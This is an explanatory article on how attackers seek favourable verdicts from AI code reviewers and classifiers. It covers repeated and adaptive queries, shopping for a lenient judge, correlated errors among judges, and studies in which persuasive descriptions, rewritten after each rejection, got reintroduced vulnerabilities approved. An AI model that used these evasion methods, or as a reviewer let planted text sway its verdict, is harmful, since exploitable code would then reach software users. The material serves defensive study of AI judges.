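# Adversaries seeking a benign verdict from AI code reviewers and classifiers

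## How AI judges give verdicts and how attackers seek a favourable one

An AI judge is a model that reads a submission from a person or program and returns a decision on it. Software projects use AI judges to review proposed code changes, security teams use them to sort malicious files from harmless ones, and online platforms use them to decide which posts and advertisements to publish. Some developers also use one to approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. Every such judge makes mistakes, and a submitter who can try repeatedly can search for them.

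In the plainest case, a contributor deliberately puts a security hole in a *pull request*, a proposed change to a software project that someone reviews before it is merged. An AI reviewer rejects the request and explains what is wrong. The contributor fixes what the explanation describes, leaves the hole exploitable, and resubmits. The reviewer finds the reported problem gone and approves the change. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on reviewers built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which approved some code that was still exploitable.

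Honest contributors also resubmit code after an AI review, so seeking a second verdict is weak evidence of an attack. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs AI reviewers on its own internal code. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) counts 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in a month, or about 2.7 each, mostly because engineers push fixes and get another review.

The *verdict* is the judge's decision, usually "benign" or "malicious", or "approve" or "reject". A *query* is one submission that gets an answer. *Feedback* is everything the submitter learns from that answer, which may be only the verdict or may also include a score, the flagged location or an explanation. A *false negative* is a harmful submission that the judge calls benign.

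### From a submission to a verdict

An AI code reviewer typically receives the changed lines, the pull request's title and description, and the earlier discussion. The submitter wrote most of this. The model reads it all as text, so it may mistake a sentence in the submission for an instruction. Attackers exploit this weakness through *prompt injection*, which malware authors have also tried.

A language model answers in text, so a review system needs a way to turn that text into a verdict. One solution is to ask for a fixed word. In *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of AI safety judges, each judge had to put SAFE or UNSAFE on a line of its own, and a small program read the word. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues let the model write freely instead. They asked it whether updates to packages in npm, the main public registry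 of JavaScript packages, looked malicious. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and trained a second, simpler classifier to sort the answers into "malicious" and "benign". This classifier can misread an answer, so the verdict can be wrong even when the model's analysis was right. Of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that the classifier read as "malicious", only 91.8% meant that to a human reader.

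In Cloudflare's system, up to seven specialised reviewers label each problem they find as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinating model discards the findings it classifies as speculative and applies fixed rules to the rest to reach a verdict. The system approves a change if it has only suggestions, or if it has a single warning and is otherwise clean. It withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings form a pattern, and blocks the merge if any finding is critical. Cloudflare describes the bias as "explicitly toward approval".

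That bias is a threshold expressed in words, and the numerical version is simpler. Suppose the judge gives each submission a score *s* from 0 (surely harmless) to 100 (surely harmful), and the operator picks a threshold *t*. The judge rejects when *s* ≥ *t* and approves otherwise. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful submissions with *s* < *t*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless submissions with *s* ≥ *t*. If the operator lowers *t*, the judge still rejects everything it rejected before and may reject more. The false-negative rate therefore falls or stays the same, while the false-alarm rate rises or stays the same.

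The counts in this table are invented. They describe one judge reading 10,000 submissions, 20 of them harmful, at three settings of the threshold.

| Reject at a score of | Harmful, rejected | Harmful, approved (false negatives) | Harmless, rejected (false alarms) | Harmless, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 12 | 8 | 10 | 9,970 |
| 70 or more | 16 | 4 | 100 | 9,880 |
| 50 or more | 19 | 1 | 800 | 9,180 |

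With the threshold at 90, a little over half of the submissions the judge rejects are harmful. At 50, it misses only one harmful submission in 20, but someone checking its rejections by hand has to open about 43 for each harmful one they find. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a judge whose scores separate harmful and harmless submissions more widely can reduce both at once.

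Harmful submissions are rare in practice, and that makes false alarms expensive. In the npm study all three models flagged 209 out of 209 malicious samples. On 2,000 ordinary updates, GPT-4o raised 8 false alarms, GPT-4-Turbo 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75. These are old models by now, but the arithmetic has not aged. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 npm updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. At GPT-4o's rate that means about 86 false alarms daily, and at Gemini's about 810. (The perfect score on malware deserves some caution as well: the samples were historical attacks, whose makers had no chance to adjust them to these detectors.)

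Operators respond by working to reduce false alarms. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, a software monitoring company, describe a judge that began with a false-alarm rate of over 10%. Six months of work on prompts, data and exclusions for known safe patterns brought it below 0.03%. They also report a *balanced accuracy* above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign changes passed. If the judge passes nearly all benign changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% implies that it misses around 13% of malicious ones. This is an estimate, since the two published figures may not come from the same test set. The judge also caught every malicious commit in a separate collection tied to known npm compromises. Still, people will tolerate a judge only if it passes nearly every change, and an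 attacker only needs a malicious change to be among those it passes.

### Who submits, and what they get to see

Anyone the project allows to propose a change can submit code for review, and for open-source software that can include strangers. Bots can submit changes too, and in August 2026 GitHub, the largest host of software projects, extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots write (GitHub, 2026). A benign verdict brings a change closer to the shared code, and from there to everyone who installs the software. Code reviewers also give unusually detailed feedback, which Gong and colleagues divide into the verdict, the location of the problem and the explanation. A reviewer that withheld the explanation would be of little use to honest contributors.

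The feedback can also change between rounds. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), later reviews of the same pull request collapse and then hide findings unrelated to the newest changes. This reduces clutter for the author, but it could also hide an older finding that hasn't been fixed.

Malware triage sorts files, packages or updates into those that need attention and those that don't. The submitter is the package's publisher or someone who has stolen the publisher's account. ClawHub, a catalogue of add-on "skills" for the AI agent OpenClaw, sends each new skill to the scanning service VirusTotal, where a language model examines what the code does. OpenClaw approves a skill automatically if the verdict is "benign" and attaches a warning if it is "suspicious". The Hacker News (2026) reported that a "malicious" verdict blocks the download and that the catalogue rescans every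 active skill daily. The maintainers called the scan "not a silver bullet". A publisher can learn a good deal by checking whether the skill went live. A submitter learns less from Datadog's judge, which sends its verdict and reasons to the company's security engineers.

Content moderation has the widest range of submitters, since it covers posts from anyone with an account and ads from anyone with a budget. A benign verdict publishes the item, often within seconds and to a large audience. The submitter usually learns only whether the item was published and perhaps which rule it broke. But posts are easy to write and quick to alter, so a submitter can compensate for the limited feedback by making many attempts.

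### Verdicts that advise and verdicts that act

An AI judge's verdict is *advisory* if a person makes the final decision and *binding* if it takes effect automatically. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's comments are advisory and do not replace the existing approval process. ClawHub's "benign" verdict is binding because the skill is then published with no further step. A false negative from a binding judge takes effect without any further check, while one from an advisory judge does damage only if it also misleads the person or makes them look less carefully.

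AI code review has been moving from giving advice to giving approvals that count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced both kinds of verdict. Every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment", which does not affect whether the change can merge. Administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If the author pushes new code after the approval, the approval lapses and Copilot has to review again, so an approval of harmless code does not cover code added later.

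Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a similar feature. A project writes a policy file that sets, for each part of its code, how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve or only comment. The documentation warns that a change can merge when no person other than its author has looked at it. If the project's GitHub rules require one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. Allowing Claude to approve changes does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the project makes approval depend on a passed review.

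The same model's verdict can thus be advisory in one project and block a merge in another, depending on a setting that an outside contributor may not be able to see. To guard against false alarms, Cloudflare lets a human reviewer force an approval whatever the AI found, which happened on 0.6% of pull requests in the first month. Wrong approvals don't automatically prompt a similar correction, because nobody complains about a change that went through smoothly.

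### Four things that often get run together

*Deceiving a judge once* means presenting something harmful as well as possible and getting a wrong verdict at the first attempt. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pull requests that bring back known vulnerabilities. It varied only the description accompanying the code and had each reviewer judge each request once. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, rejected over 80% of the changes that had got past it under the description that worked best on it when the identical code came with other descriptions. The benchmark excludes attackers who adapt to feedback, as Melo and colleagues note, so its results show how easily a judge errs, but not how much more often it would err if an attacker kept trying.

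*Repeating the same submission* requires no skill. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge can reach different verdicts on the same file. The submitter learns nothing between attempts and relies on chance. This fails if the judge always gives the same verdict on identical input, or stores its first verdict and returns it every time.

In *revising after feedback*, the attacker uses each answer to shape the next attempt, as the contributor does with the pull request. This makes it an *adaptive attack*. Even a consistent judge can still be fooled, because it reads a different submission each time. An attack has not succeeded if the contributor removes the harm before getting approval, so the *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the judge approves a submission that is still harmful. Gong and colleagues ran a working exploit against the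 approved code to establish that it was still harmful.

An attacker who can *choose among judges* can seek a favourable verdict without changing the submission. *RAILS* (2026), a study of payment between AI agents, gave judges 30 pairs of work reports. The two reports in each pair were worded identically, but one came from sound work and the other from defective work. The share of defective work that a judge cleared ranged from zero to 96.7%, depending on the model. Mistral Large cleared 86.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 30%. The strict judges were no more discerning, because nothing in the text distinguished the two reports, and a judge that refused the defective work also refused the matching sound work. In the terms of the table above, the judges set different thresholds but had no useful score to apply them to. A submitter free to pick the judge could have got almost any verdict,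 but the choice would not have changed how informative the verdict was.

How much that freedom helps a submitter also depends on how a system combines its judges' verdicts. Copilot's default reviews now use three reviewer models and a fourth that merges their findings, and the submitter can't keep only the most lenient of the three reviews. If a project accepts approval from any one of several judges, a submission only has to satisfy the most lenient one.

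The distinctions also matter for defence. *Stateful detection* means examining a submitter's query history as well as each query alone. This makes identical resubmissions easy to find, but revisions are harder to spot because they resemble ordinary work. If a submitter spreads attempts over judges with different operators, no operator has the full history.

### Verdict shopping and verdict-laundering

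*Verdict shopping* means submitting repeatedly, with or without changes, to the same judge or different ones, until one verdict is favourable. A deception that succeeds on the first attempt is not verdict shopping. The definition does not depend on intent, so it includes a developer who reruns a flaky reviewer until it stops raising a false alarm. An attacker's case differs because the submission is harmful.

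*Verdict-laundering*, which can follow, means presenting a favourable verdict, however it was obtained, as independent proof that something is safe. This is a descriptive label, not an established term. The closest published term is "verification-status laundering", which Hu (2026) uses in *Silence Is Endorsement* for a fault in chains of AI agents, where one agent passes on the claim that an action is authorised but omits that nobody checked it. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses "evaluator laundering" for a different problem, the circularity of having one language model vouch for another's output. Neither problem requires an attacker or a verdict that somebody shopped around for.

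Melo and colleagues come close to describing shopping, though they don't name it. They call it unsafe to treat a review agent's approval as evidence of adequate vetting unless the review verified the claims that led to the approval. Shopping adds another reason for doubt, because an approval doesn't show how many times the attacker tried before getting it.

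## What repeated queries can gain in theory

Suppose a judge approves a certain harmful submission with probability *p*, and the submitter makes *n* tries. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, each try fails with probability 1 − *p* and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false negative is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

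With *p* = 2% and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one benign verdict is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. By the same formula, the chance passes one half at the 35th try and 95% at the 149th, even though the judge catches 98% of harmful submissions.

### Why independence misleads

The formula needs one value of *p* that holds for every try, and operators rarely have such a number. They can measure a false-negative rate, but that is an average over many harmful submissions, and the judge may always catch some of these and often miss others. Suppose half can never pass and the other half pass 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but a submitter who sends one of these submissions 50 times has an even chance of having one that can never pass. If it is one of the others, at least one of the 50 tries passes with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, about 87%. The overall chance of success is half of that, about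 44%.

The three pools in this table all average 2%. In each case the submitter gets one submission from the pool and keeps sending it.

| Chance that a single try passes | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every submission | 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 4% | 2% | 57% | 95% |
| 4% for half, 0% for the other half | 2% | 44% | 50% |

For a given average success rate per try, variation in that rate between submissions always lowers the chance of success over repeated tries. Easy submissions get through early, so more tries on them add nothing, while hard ones keep failing.

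Real data show the same pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined language models' repeated tries at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. For any single problem or request, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average across all problems or requests improved much more slowly because a small share of them were very hard. One small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, was an exception because it complied with every harmful request within the allotted tries, so no hard cases remained to slow the average.

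Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that this slow improvement depends on how many cases have a success chance close to zero. In the table's evenly spread pool, ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many failures, so 5,000 tries would succeed in 99.5% of cases. An operator who knows only the 2% average can't tell which row applies.

The chance of success is 64% again if the submitter draws a new submission from the pool for each try, because each try then has the same 2% chance. The benefit of *n* tries therefore depends on how much the submissions differ in the features that affect the judge's verdict. Fifty near-copies with the same fatal flaw have little more chance of success than a single try.

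Identical copies are the extreme case. A deterministic judge always returns the same verdict on the same input, so *p* for any one submission is either 0 or 1, and a submission that fails once will fail again every time it is resubmitted unchanged.

Setting a language model's *temperature* to zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed their verdict on identical input. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions. Both models are small and old by now, but newer ones may also vary, because the likely causes are rounding in the arithmetic and the way providers batch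 requests. Storing the first verdict and returning it whenever the same input is resubmitted avoids the problem.

### How much the answers reveal

Against a consistent judge, the submitter has to change the submission, and earlier answers may help in choosing the change. But if the submitter sees only the verdict and stops at the first approval, every earlier answer must have been a rejection. The submitter could therefore have listed every submission in order before starting, making any random choices then too, so the attack is in effect not adaptive, even if it looks that way.

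Such a list can be long, and its author may know a great deal about AI judges in general, but it can exploit the peculiarities of this judge only by luck.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) includes a theorem that bounds how much choosing each step based on earlier answers can raise the probability of error. The paper is about analysts who reuse a dataset, but the counting argument applies more generally. If all the answers so far fit in *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and so at most 2ᵏ different next steps. If each of those steps would go wrong with probability at most β when chosen in advance, then the step the adaptive analyst takes goes wrong with probability at most 2ᵏ × β.

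For a judge, "going wrong" means approving something harmful. Suppose accidents of training give any submission written in advance a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a blind spot in the judge. The chance that at least one submission from a fixed list of 20 succeeds is then at most 20 in a million. If the submitter instead chooses each submission based on the earlier verdicts, and can continue after approvals as well as rejections, each verdict splits the plan in two, and a full plan for 20 queries contains 1,048,575 different submissions. The same calculation now gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing, but this doesn't prove that an attacker could find the right path through the plan.

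With fuller feedback, the attacker is no longer restricted to a fixed list. A score shows whether a revision brought the submission closer to approval, even when the verdict stays the same. An explanation may identify exactly what caused the rejection. The attacker can also send harmless probes, which are submissions meant only to test how the judge reacts. Either verdict on a probe is informative, and an approval doesn't end the attempt. A judge that returns only verdicts can therefore still reveal a good deal to an attacker who uses harmless probes.

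In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) found that, across seven language models, the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information each response revealed. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the model's answers, and a few dozen when they also saw its reasoning. The targets were models that answer users, not models that act as judges, so the inverse relationship is a better guide to attacks on AI reviewers than the query counts are. The experiments in which code is revised after each review measure what an attacker gains from fuller feedback from an AI reviewer.

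### Adaptive data analysis and the Ladder

Statisticians had met the same difficulty without an attacker. Suppose an analyst uses a random sample to answer a series of questions about a population, such as what share of people have some trait. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample needed for reliable answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst sees exact sample averages, the sample may have to grow in direct proportion to the number of questions. Going from a thousand questions to a million doubles the sample needed when the questions are fixed in advance, but may multiply it by a thousand when they depend on earlier answers.

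The exact answers cause the problem because they reveal quirks of this sample as well as facts about the population. The analyst can then, even unintentionally, ask a later question for which those quirks make the sample's answer badly wrong. Similarly, an attacker who revises a submission until a judge approves it may be fitting that judge's quirks without removing any of the harm.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to every answer. They took the technique from *differential privacy*, which uses noise to limit how much any single record can influence what an analyst sees. In a simple, fast version, the sample has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A second algorithm reduces this almost to the logarithm, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data. The guarantees assume that the records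 are independent random draws from one population and that the analyst accepts answers that are correct only to within a set tolerance. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later tightened the bounds.

Machine learning competitions face a version of this problem with real adversaries. The organiser scores competitors' predictions against hidden answers and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Competitors who adjust their predictions in response to their scores can climb the leaderboard without getting better at the task. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a simple rule against this. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

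The Ladder's guarantee covers any strategy and any number of submissions. With *n* submissions, *m* hidden test examples and a suitable margin, the displayed best score very likely differs from the true best by at most a constant times the cube root of (log(*nm*)/*m*). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of *n*. For 4,000 test examples, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can make the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times larger, while the Ladder's error bound rises by about 13%.

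The proof again works by counting possible histories. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a competitor can beat the previous best by the margin only a limited number of times. Every other answer is "no change". A short description is therefore enough to record the whole history, however many submissions it contains, so the competitor has learned little about the hidden answers.

The guarantee assumes that the test examples are independent draws from a single distribution, that the loss on each example is bounded, and, in the basic version, that each competitor has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Honest competitors seem to lose little. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking.

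The Ladder is a useful analogy for an AI judge but not a ready-made defence. It keeps a competitor's published score close to their true performance on average, whereas an attacker facing a code reviewer needs only one wrong approval. The weakness that allows that approval may have existed before anyone sent a query, and no rule about publishing scores removes it. As with the Ladder, a system that returns "no change" almost every time gives a persistent submitter little information to exploit, but it also gives an honest submitter little help.

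### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker can search for a benign verdict even without seeing scores or explanations. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) considered an attacker, such as a spammer, who wants to get a message past a filter with as little change as possible and sees only whether the filter accepts each message. They proved that for a broad family of simple classifiers, the number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of features the classifier uses. Doubling the number of features multiplies the number of queries by a limited factor, whereas exponential growth would square it. The family includes every classifier whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

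The attacker also needs only one useful input that the classifier labels benign. Finding one is easier than reconstructing the classifier, which can take exponentially many queries for regions of this kind.

Nelson and colleagues assume conditions that favor the attacker. The classifier is deterministic and never changes, the attacker knows which features it uses, and every combination of features is a legitimate query. None of these assumptions fits a language model that reads code well. Nobody can list such a model's features, and the region it accepts is surely not convex. The theorem still refutes the general idea that evasion is impractical when the attacker sees only the verdict.

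*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) sets a minimum on the number of queries needed by an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows how the defender trains classifiers, but not which training examples were used for the one under attack. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of different attacks the attacker might end up choosing. If any one attack would work against only a millionth of the classifiers that training could have produced, the attacker needs about 20 answers to be nearly sure of choosing one that works. The less predictable the line between "accept" and "reject", the more queries the attacker needs.

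For one artificial task, Głuch and Urbanke proved that this minimum grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They used a *nearest-neighbour* classifier, which gives each item the label of the most similar training example, so an attacker who has explored one region knows almost nothing about the others. They suspect that neural networks may be far less secure in this respect, but they have no proof for networks of the size that people use as judges.

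All these results count every query equally, but on a real system a rejected query can get an attacker's account throttled or suspended, while an accepted one passes unnoticed, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) pointed out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. They found that existing attacks made large numbers of rejected queries. Their own attacks made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, though some needed many more queries in total. That still left a few hundred rejected queries, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) considers more than enough to alert a defender. A search that needs few queries in theory may therefore be easy to notice in practice, provided that somebody counts the queries. The section on query limits discusses how well that works.

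### Choosing among judges

A submitter who can't persuade one judge may try another, a practice economists have studied as *ratings shopping*. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely they are to default. The company issuing a bond pays for the rating, and may be able to see several ratings and publish only the best.

Shopping distorts the result even if every agency is honest. The judge in the earlier example scores submissions from 0 to 100 for harm and rejects at 70 or more. Suppose several such judges score a harmful submission that deserves an 80, and each judge's score has an independent, bell-shaped error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single score then averages 80, the lowest of two about 74, the lowest of five about 68, and the lowest of ten about 65. A submitter who reports only the lowest score presents a biased result, even though no judge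 leans towards leniency. By the repeated-tries formula, with judges in place of tries, the chance of getting at least one score below 70 is about 16% with one judge, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

Shopping helps the submitter more when opinions differ more widely. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, the lowest of ten scores would still average about 77, and the submitter would almost certainly have wasted the effort. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) centres its explanation of inflated ratings before the financial crisis on this effect. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers have little reason to shop, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. By the same reasoning, an attacker would gain most from a choice of judges when the submission is hard to assess, such as a long and intricate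 code change.

Shopping also depends on an audience that takes the published rating at face value. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an investment that is good or bad with equal probability, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the agency's report and then decides whether to pay for its publication. Sophisticated investors allow for the possibility that a missing rating is a bad one, but trusting investors don't. Under a broad range of conditions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one, because the issuer has more chances to get a good rating to show to trusting investors. This happens even though two agencies should give investors more information.

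Bolton and colleagues also examined remedies. If issuers have to pay before they see the rating, agencies no longer have a reason to inflate it. Issuers can still hide ratings they dislike, however, unless a regulator requires them to disclose every rating they obtain. With AI judges, charging for each query would make shopping for an approval more expensive but leave the final approval as misleading as before. If submitters had to disclose every verdict, someone who saw one approval and nine rejections could discount the approval. Disclosure would not help when a submitter already knows which judge is lenient, because they could go straight to that judge and have no rejections to disclose.

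### Requiring every judge to approve

Extra judges can help or hinder the attacker, depending on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose each of *k* judges independently wrongly approves a harmful submission with probability *p*. The chance of a false negative is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ if any one judge can approve the submission, and *p*ᵏ if all of them must. Five of the 16% judges above would let the harmful submission through 58% of the time under an any-judge rule and about once in 10,000 times under an all-judges rule. When judges differ in strictness, an all-judges rule is at least as strict as the strictest of them.

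Requiring every judge to approve a submission also means rejecting more harmless work from honest submitters. If each of five independent judges wrongly rejects 4% of harmless submissions, the rule rejects about 18% of them, which few software teams would put up with.

The once-in-10,000 figure also assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that 1% of an attacker's possible submissions fool all five judges for the same reason, perhaps a gap in what all the models learned. The rule's false-negative rate is then at least 1%, a hundred times higher, and adding more judges with the same gap won't reduce it. An attacker who draws 50 fresh submissions has about a 40% chance of finding one that fools all five. Under an any-judge rule, shared errors lower the attacker's chances, because a second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first adds no new way to get a benign verdict.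 If all the judges make identical errors, both rules give the same result as one judge.

AI judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the standard formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These items were not chosen to fool the panel, but an attacker who needs every judge's approval would be looking for items like them.

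Mixing different models helps only partly because they still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Model family mattered on one dataset, but the ten judges there still amounted to fewer than 3.4 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. In the same study, more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate one may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the whole panel makes together.

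## Experiments that change the explanation but not the code

The wording is the easiest thing for a submitter to revise. A pull request has a title, a description and commit messages (short notes on each step of the change), and the code usually contains comments, which don't affect how the program runs. If a researcher keeps the harmful code fixed and varies only this text, a consistent change in the verdict must come from the text. In some experiments of this kind, the text made almost no difference, while in others it got more than 90% of the vulnerable code past the AI judge. Much of this difference depends on whether the attacker could read the judge's objections and try again.

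### One attempt, no feedback

For SEVRA-Bench, the one-attempt test of persuasive descriptions mentioned earlier, Melo and colleagues reversed 150 published security fixes to reintroduce vulnerabilities. Language models then described each reversal in 15 ways, for instance as routine maintenance, which produced 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues kept the 1,062 that got past at least one of two inexpensive reviewers and gave these to eight review agents. The agents could read the changed code and search the rest of the project, but their instructions did not mention security.

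The three best reviewers, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the vulnerable changes under every kind of description. The weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 40% under the descriptions that helped the attacker most and about half under those that helped least. The most effective description also varied by reviewer. An emotional appeal cut the rejection rate of xAI's Grok Code Fast to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80% of the changes described that way.

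These rates come from a deliberately hard set. The filter removed 1,188 requests that both cheap reviewers had rejected, so the eight agents would probably catch more of an unfiltered sample. Those two reviewers were also among the eight, and their scores look especially poor because every remaining case had already fooled at least one of them.

A reviewer can reject a change without understanding the danger. For bugs where a program uses memory it has already released, the agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the change for an explicit security reason in only 30% and 20% of cases, respectively. They often noticed a programming error without explaining how anyone could exploit it.

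Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested misleading comments in code and found almost no effect. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, once with the comments and once without. Thornton wrote the comments in advance, without tailoring them to any model. Without comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities and the three open-weight models found 53% to 72%. Comments claiming the code was safe changed these rates by no more than about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, missed four vulnerabilities it had found without the comments, and found four it had missed.

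The result rules out a large effect of fixed comments on these programs, but not a small one. Thornton calculated that if a model had lost five detections and gained none, the change would still have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions, but only on 30 programs, which were easier than the rest.

Two differences in design may explain why persuasive text had a larger effect in SEVRA-Bench than in Thornton's study. Thornton told the models to look for vulnerabilities, whereas Melo and colleagues asked for a general review. Thornton's programs were also typically 15 to 60 lines long, so the evidence against a false comment was usually easy to find. In a real project, a reviewer may have to search many files to check a claim.

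Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test the company ran after finding comments addressed to AI judges in real malicious scripts. Its researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, inserted varying numbers of comments claiming the code was safe, and made 18,400 calls to seven unnamed models. They did not revise the scripts in response to the verdicts. Without the added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Twenty comments or fewer cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. A thousand comments raised another's to 91%, apparently because so much repetition looked suspicious.

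File size made a much bigger difference. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without the comments. The large files were mostly legitimate library code, with a little malicious code inside.

File size may also explain another Cloudflare finding. Detection averaged 53.3% when the added comments made up less than 1% of a file and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare takes this as evidence that comments stop deceiving the models and start exposing the attacker as they become denser. But 20 comments are a tiny share of a huge file and a noticeable share of a small one, so the under-1% group probably contains many large files, which the models tended to miss anyway. The sample also included no harmless scripts, so the models may have reached 99% by flagging anything full of safety claims, whatever the code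 does.

The models' input limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, and Cloudflare truncated scripts that exceeded them. No model can have read a 3-megabyte script in full, and some may never have received the malicious lines. Truncation explains only some of the misses, since Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fit within their limits. But truncation is easier to fix than the other causes, because an operator can refuse to count a file as benign unless the model has read all of it.

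### Revising the text after each rejection

An attacker who sees an AI reviewer's reasons for rejecting a change can rewrite the explanation to address them. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) reintroduced 33 published vulnerabilities into private copies of 20 open-source projects. Each project uses one of two AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed 17 of the vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the other 16. A language model acted as the attacker and wrote a description arguing that the change was necessary and safe. If the reviewer objected, the model read the review and rewrote the description. It could do this up to ten times, without changing the working code.

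The table counts the vulnerable changes that each reviewer did not clearly reject.

| Text that the reviewer saw | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 1 | 3 |
| First persuasive description | 8 | 7 |
| Persuasive text after up to ten revisions | 17 | 15 |
| Revised text, description hidden | 5 | 11 |
| Revised text, description, commit message and comments hidden | 1 | 3 |

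Claude Code had approved every change by the fourth revision, and each round cost the attacker less than $2. The one attack that failed used a vulnerability in pgAdmin, a database tool, that lets an outsider run any text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the same dangerous function call in every round, whatever the accompanying text said. CodeRabbit let three changes through with a plain description because of a bug in the service itself. When Alexopoulos and colleagues emulated a fix for the bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three.

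Alexopoulos and colleagues also tried stock claims of authority or correctness in 264 tests, and these were much less effective. A rejection became an approval in only one test, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. In one case, the claims led Claude Code to reject a change that it had approved with a plain description, because it detected that the new description contradicted the code. This agrees with Thornton's finding that text written without regard to the judge's reasoning has little effect.

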